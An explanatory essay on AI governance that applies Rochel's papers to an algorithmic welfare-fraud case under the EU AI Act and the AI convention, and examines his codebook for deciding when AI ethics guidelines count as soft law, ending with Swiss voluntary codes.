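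If each missed fraud costs 5,000 francs, the lower threshold saves 125,000 francs before investigation costs, or about 926 francs for each additional honest claim it freezes. An office that chooses 50 to save money is therefore valuing the harm of a month without benefits at less than 926 francs, perhaps without realizing it. The model is the same at both thresholds, and so is its AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases.

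### Applying the papers to the AI Act and the convention

Rochel's two papers predate both the AI Act and the AI convention, so applying them to these texts goes beyond what he argued there.

If the Lausanne firm sells its program to a German city, it is the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. Its risk management must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", for which the Act gives no figure. This duty resembles Rochel's evaluative norms, since the law requires a judgment and the provider must make it first. Ethical reasoning would help the firm see that a frozen payment is a serious harm and that people with irregular incomes suffer it most. Following the engineering paper, the firm would record why it chose its threshold and warn the city what happens if it picks a lower one. The firm might conclude that a threshold of 50 is acceptable only if the office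 keeps paying until a member of staff has looked at the claim. The same 180 people would then have to answer some questions, but they would not go a month without money.

Switzerland still has to write the rules to implement the convention's principle of equality. Suppose a canton buys the same program. At a threshold of 70, it freezes 10% of honest claims from people with irregular incomes and 2.5% of the others. At 50, it freezes 40% and 10%. The ratio stays at four to one, but the gap grows from 7.5 to 30 percentage points. A legal limit on the ratio would treat the two thresholds alike, while a limit on the gap would favour 70. Legislators would also have to decide whether irregular income matters in itself or only as a proxy for something like sex or origin.

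They could use reflective equilibrium to test a draft rule against cases like this one. Non-domination supports the convention's rule that people must be able to contest such decisions, and would also require that whoever hears the complaint have the power to release the money. In Floridi's terms this is hard ethics, because it shapes a law that doesn't exist yet. Van Dijk and Casiraghi's objection applies less to it than to a company's own assessment, since Parliament, and possibly the voters, would make the final decision.

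### What general-purpose models change

Rochel and Evéquoz submitted their paper in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. They describe engineers who prepare data and configure a model for a known task. Today, the Lausanne firm might instead take another company's general-purpose model and give it written instructions to look for signs of fraud. The firm would know little about the training data, so it couldn't document the categories or explain how anyone had filled the gaps. The model's developer would know more about the data but couldn't ask about the project's objectives, because thousands of customers will use the model for different things. Rochel and Evéquoz make responsibility depend on knowing how the client will use the system, but the developer may never find out, even though it made many of the important choices.

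Most of what the paper says about the later work still holds. Someone still has to set the threshold, choose the test cases and tell the city what the program gets wrong. Old problems can now also arise in the written instructions. Telling the model to "flag unusual income patterns" would be enough to disadvantage people with irregular incomes. If the firm lets an AI agent clean the records and pick the settings, the paper's point about leaving the selection to an algorithm applies again. The firm has chosen to delegate, and it owes people a justification for that choice.

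Non-domination may be more relevant now than in 2020. A supplier can change or withdraw its model, and after an update a score of 70 may no longer mean what it did when the firm tested the program. The firm and the city then depend on a company that may have no obligation to consider their interests, let alone those of the claimants. Conscientious engineers at the firm can't solve this, but a contract or a law could require the supplier to document its model and give notice of changes.

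## When does an ethical guideline on AI count as law?

Google, UNESCO, Dubai's smart-city agency and an international union federation have all published principles for AI. None of these texts is binding in the way a treaty is, but the organisations behind such guidelines often call them "soft law", meaning norms that are not fully binding but may still have legal effects. Rochel suspects that the label is sometimes a rhetorical attempt to make ethics look like law. In his *Tilburg Law Review* article, where he also warns against technological exceptionalism, he asks which guidelines deserve the label.

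Rochel says it depends on one's theory of international law. Lawyers who think only states and their organisations can make international law will accept few guidelines, while those who care about how norms influence later law will accept many more. Some lawyers reject any category in between, because they think a norm is either law or it isn't. Rochel breaks the rival definitions into components and checks each guideline for each component, without endorsing a definition himself. Readers can then choose a definition and see which documents meet it.

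### The codebook

Rochel's codebook has three parameters. The first is whether a norm is binding. In international law, a norm is binding if it comes from a treaty, a custom or a general principle of law. A custom exists when states consistently do something because they believe the law requires it. If a norm's status is unclear, the codebook classes it as soft law. All the guidelines Rochel studied are non-binding, so none of them is excluded by this parameter.

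The second parameter is who created the norm, which may be a state, an international organisation, an NGO, a company, a research institution or a mix of these. The entry on soft law in a standard encyclopedia of international law limits the term to norms created by states and other "subjects of international law", mainly intergovernmental organisations. Rochel includes norms from all creators, since readers who hold the narrower view can filter out the rest.

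The third parameter is the norm's effects, which Rochel divides into "legal effects" and weaker "legally relevant effects". A legal effect can arise through good faith, the principle that a state shouldn't contradict its own conduct. If a government announces that its army will never let a machine choose targets alone, other states may expect it to act accordingly. Many similar announcements could also be early evidence of a new custom. A norm has the weaker effects when it prepares a binding rule, guides the interpretation of existing law, or gives people a forum to work out what the law should address.

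| Possible effect | What the researchers score | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith commitment, or evidence of a new custom | How far the document represents the official position of the state or organisation | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| | How firmly its wording commits them | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Step towards hard law | Whether the text could continue on a path to binding law | yes or no |
| Guidance on interpretation | The issuer's expertise, its power, and how inclusive the drafting was | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each |
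| Political forum | How inclusive the drafting was (the same score again) | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

Rochel sets no total score at which a document becomes soft law. The scores for guidance measure how strong a claim the issuer has to be heard, not whether anyone listens, so a law faculty could get full marks for expertise with a text that no judge has read.

### The documents

Rochel started from a collection that Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard had compiled to find values shared across AI guidelines. They had kept only documents that say what people ought to do and propose principles of their own, and had left out early legislation. Rochel wanted texts on their way to becoming law, so he relaxed the last rule. He added UN documents and other recent texts, and replaced old versions with newer ones where he could. He counts 41 documents in the article, but its annex lists 43 titles. One of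 these, a set of principles from the Chinese company Tencent, also appears among the documents he says he dropped.

This is a small sample. Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 AI soft laws published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period, according to Tech Monitor. One of the researchers, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, said in Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021) that they had looked for soft law on AI regardless of issue, institution or jurisdiction. Rochel does not claim that his sample is complete. He wanted to test whether his categories work, and a few dozen varied documents may be enough for that, though not for estimating what share of the world's AI guidelines are soft law.

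He and two research assistants tagged the documents in three rounds, giving each document one set of tags.

### Four types of soft law

Four types emerged from the tagging. Rochel treats them as lenses for looking at the field, and a document can fit more than one.

**Soft law from states and international organisations** comes closest to the traditional idea. In 2018 the mathematician Cédric Villani wrote a report on AI for the French prime minister, and President Macron based the national strategy on it. Rochel thinks other countries can expect France to act in line with the report, even though it isn't a statute. He gave national strategies only 0.5 for wording because their commitments are vague. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics scores highly because its member states agreed on it. The experts who wrote the first draft could not speak for those states, so their text has a much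 weaker claim to count as law.

**Process-oriented soft law** matters because of who took part in making it. Rochel's example is the Montréal Declaration of 2018, which came out of a broad public process. Far fewer kinds of people had a say in the common position on AI produced by the G20's ministers. Participants influence later law by deciding which problems count, for instance whether AI is mainly an issue of liability or of data protection.

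**Expertise-oriented soft law** offers guidance on what existing norms mean. Research institutions and NGOs write much of it, and so do companies, which also have business interests. These groups usually want to reinterpret abstract norms, such as human rights or accountability. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the NGO Article 36 helped establish the phrase "meaningful human control". A guideline that explains what this control requires could be soft law even before a government adopts its interpretation, although Rochel calls it only potential soft law at that stage.

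**De facto standards** are technical rules that a professional community accepts. The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, writes many of them. A court can bring such a standard into the law by treating it as the state of the art, for example when it decides whether a manufacturer was careful enough.

### One document, three answers

Rochel's annex includes the EU's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI", a 41-page text that an expert group appointed by the European Commission completed in April 2019. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from Rochel.

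The guidelines are not binding, and a group of academics, companies and civil society created them. They score at most 0.5 for representing the EU, because the Commission chose the experts but did not write the text. They score 0 for commitment, because they set out what developers should do but do not commit the EU to anything. They count as a step towards hard law, a category that Rochel found useful only for the EU's internal process. The group scores 1 for expertise and perhaps 0.5 each for power and inclusiveness.

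A strict definition of soft law requires a legal effect produced by a state or an international organisation, so the guidelines do not qualify. Under the loosest definition, they have been soft law since 2019, because experts with a good claim to be heard were offering guidance on how to understand rights and duties. Rochel also mentions an intermediate definition, under which guidance counts only once relevant institutions refer to it. The guidelines would not have met this definition when they were published, but they do now, because recital 27 of the EU AI Act refers to them and encourages people to use their principles when designing AI and drafting codes of conduct.

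The guidelines gained their influence through EU legislation, not through custom among states, which largely fits Burri's view that ethical norms on AI sideline international law. The codebook is built on theories of international law, so this route fits it awkwardly. It can record the influence as a step towards hard law, but not under its strongest category, "legal effects".

The example also shows that tagging whole documents, as Rochel does, hides differences in the current legal status of the guidelines' seven requirements. Much of the privacy requirement was already binding under the GDPR, and human oversight will become binding for high-risk systems, while the requirement on social and environmental well-being is still mostly voluntary. Rochel acknowledges that a detailed study should treat each prescription as a separate data point, but thinks tagging whole documents is enough for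 a proof of concept.

He also admits that it isn't obvious whether to measure a company's power by its revenue, its users or its political contacts, and that Chinese documents were hard to score because their issuers may be close to the government. Ideally, several researchers would justify every disputed score to each other, but that takes a larger team than he had. Instead, he publishes the scores and lets others challenge them, much as people revise Wikipedia entries.

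Rochel also considers the criticism that his method turns every public statement of principle into soft law. He replies that a document may qualify in one respect and fail in others, so it is better to ask which part qualifies, and on whose definition, than whether the whole document does. This is a fair reply for a researcher, but it is less helpful to a judge who must decide whether to take a guideline into account. She still has to choose a definition, and Rochel says descriptive results cannot settle such normative disputes.

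### Do companies write guidelines to avoid laws?

Delacroix and Wagner (2021) argue in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* that the true purpose of corporate ethics boards and guidelines is political. If these boards and guidelines prevent legal regulation, or at least reduce its scope, "they will have done their job". Delacroix and Wagner also observe that many public declarations on AI, including the G7's, give nobody clear responsibility for carrying them out.

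Their complaint also applies to the December 2018 draft by the EU's expert group, which turned fundamental rights into principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". People can go to court if a state violates their freedom of expression, but it is hard to imagine suing over a failure to do good. If officials treated the principles as a summary of the rights, people would lose legal protection they already had.

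The evidence on companies' motives is less clear. Google dissolved an AI ethics board little more than a week after setting it up, because staff and the public objected to its members and remit. Delacroix and Wagner themselves note that Microsoft and Facebook had asked for more regulation in some areas, including facial recognition, though a company can want a law and still want to write most of it. Delacroix and Wagner recommend stronger professional institutions like those in British healthcare, where ethics and regulation have developed together, and don't conclude that ethics is useless.

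Rochel's method can show how weak a company's legal claim is. He gave companies and civil society groups 0 for both legal effects because their promises have no direct relevance in international law. He also records power separately from expertise, and finds it the most troubling source of influence because law is supposed to restrain power. A company guideline that scored 1 for power and 0 for inclusiveness would give good reason for suspicion.

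Readers can't tell from the scores why the company wrote the guideline. Two firms of equal size that published identical principles would get the same tags under the codebook, even if one lobbied against the EU AI Act and the other supported it. To test the objection, a researcher would have to compare the dates of the guidelines with lobbying records and successive drafts of the law. Rochel leaves that kind of work to political scientists.

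If a company's principles count as soft law, its lobbyists can tell legislators that the field already has law of a kind. The strict definition rules out this argument for companies, but also for civil society groups, whose guidelines may be the only ones that the people affected helped to write.

The codebook also has no score for enforcement, so it would not distinguish an audited promise from an unaudited one. In a recent case, several large AI companies committed in the United States to developing voluntary safety standards, as reported in Netzwoche's *KI-Giganten verpflichten sich zu freiwilligen Sicherheitsstandards* (2026). The agreement provides for independent auditors and for measures to stop AI systems from accessing technical infrastructure in unintended ways. Outside auditors would partly answer Delacroix and Wagner's complaint about responsibility.

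### Binding rules in the EU, voluntary codes in Switzerland

Since Rochel's article appeared, part of the field has moved out of soft law. Transparency was one of the seven requirements of 2019. Providers now face heavy fines if they don't make clear that a chatbot is a machine, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *EU führt Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Inhalte und -Dienste ein* (2026). Rochel's first parameter, which previously had nothing to exclude, now excludes such duties from soft law.

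The AI convention won't bind Switzerland until ratification. But the government has signed a formal treaty text, so the commitment would score 1 for representation and probably 1 for wording. For now, it would count as soft law even under the strict definition.

Switzerland also plans measures that are meant to stay voluntary, including guidelines and self-commitments, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). Swiss IT Magazine also lists industry standards and dialogues within each industry. The Federal Council had already adopted seven guidelines on AI for its own administration in 2020, according to the Federal Office of Communications. Kugler (2026) notes in *Wie Schweizer Firmen KI verantwortungsbewusst einsetzen* that dozens of companies have published their own principles too.

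The most concrete new measure is the "Handreichung für einen KI-Kodex" ("guidance for an AI code"), which BAKOM published in October 2026 as a toolbox for associations and companies that want to set up voluntary measures. Rochel has not classified it, but his codebook gives a fairly clear result:

- **Binding status and creator:** it is non-binding, and a state created it.
- **Legal effects:** it gets 0.5 for representation, because a federal office published it and the government only took note of the work. It gets 0 for commitment, since a toolbox for other people's promises is not a promise by Switzerland.
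- **Step towards hard law:** no, because the Federal Office of Justice is preparing the binding rules separately.
- **Guidance:** it scores well for expertise and 0.5 for power, as BAKOM can recommend a code but not impose one. The score for inclusiveness depends on how far companies, associations and the people affected helped to write it.

The toolbox therefore does not meet the strict definition, even though a state wrote it. Under the loosest definition, it counts as expertise-oriented soft law if it helps firms understand duties they already have, such as those under data protection law.

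The codes that come out of it could matter more. Suppose the Swiss insurers' association adopted one that required a human to review every claim an AI system rejects. Under the codebook, it would score 0 for legal effects because companies created it. But if most insurers followed it, a Swiss court might use it to decide how careful an insurer should have been. Swiss courts already judge skiers' conduct by the rules of the International Ski Federation, a private sports body. An insurer that advertised its compliance and then let the AI system reject claims without human review could also face a claim for misleading customers under unfair competition law. Both effects would arise in domestic law, which the codebook covers only in part.

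Associations still have a few months to adopt codes before the consultation on the binding rules opens. They could then argue that their industry needs no further law, as Delacroix and Wagner would expect. Or the Federal Office of Justice could borrow a clause that had worked well from one of the codes, and that code's tag for "step towards hard law" would change to yes.
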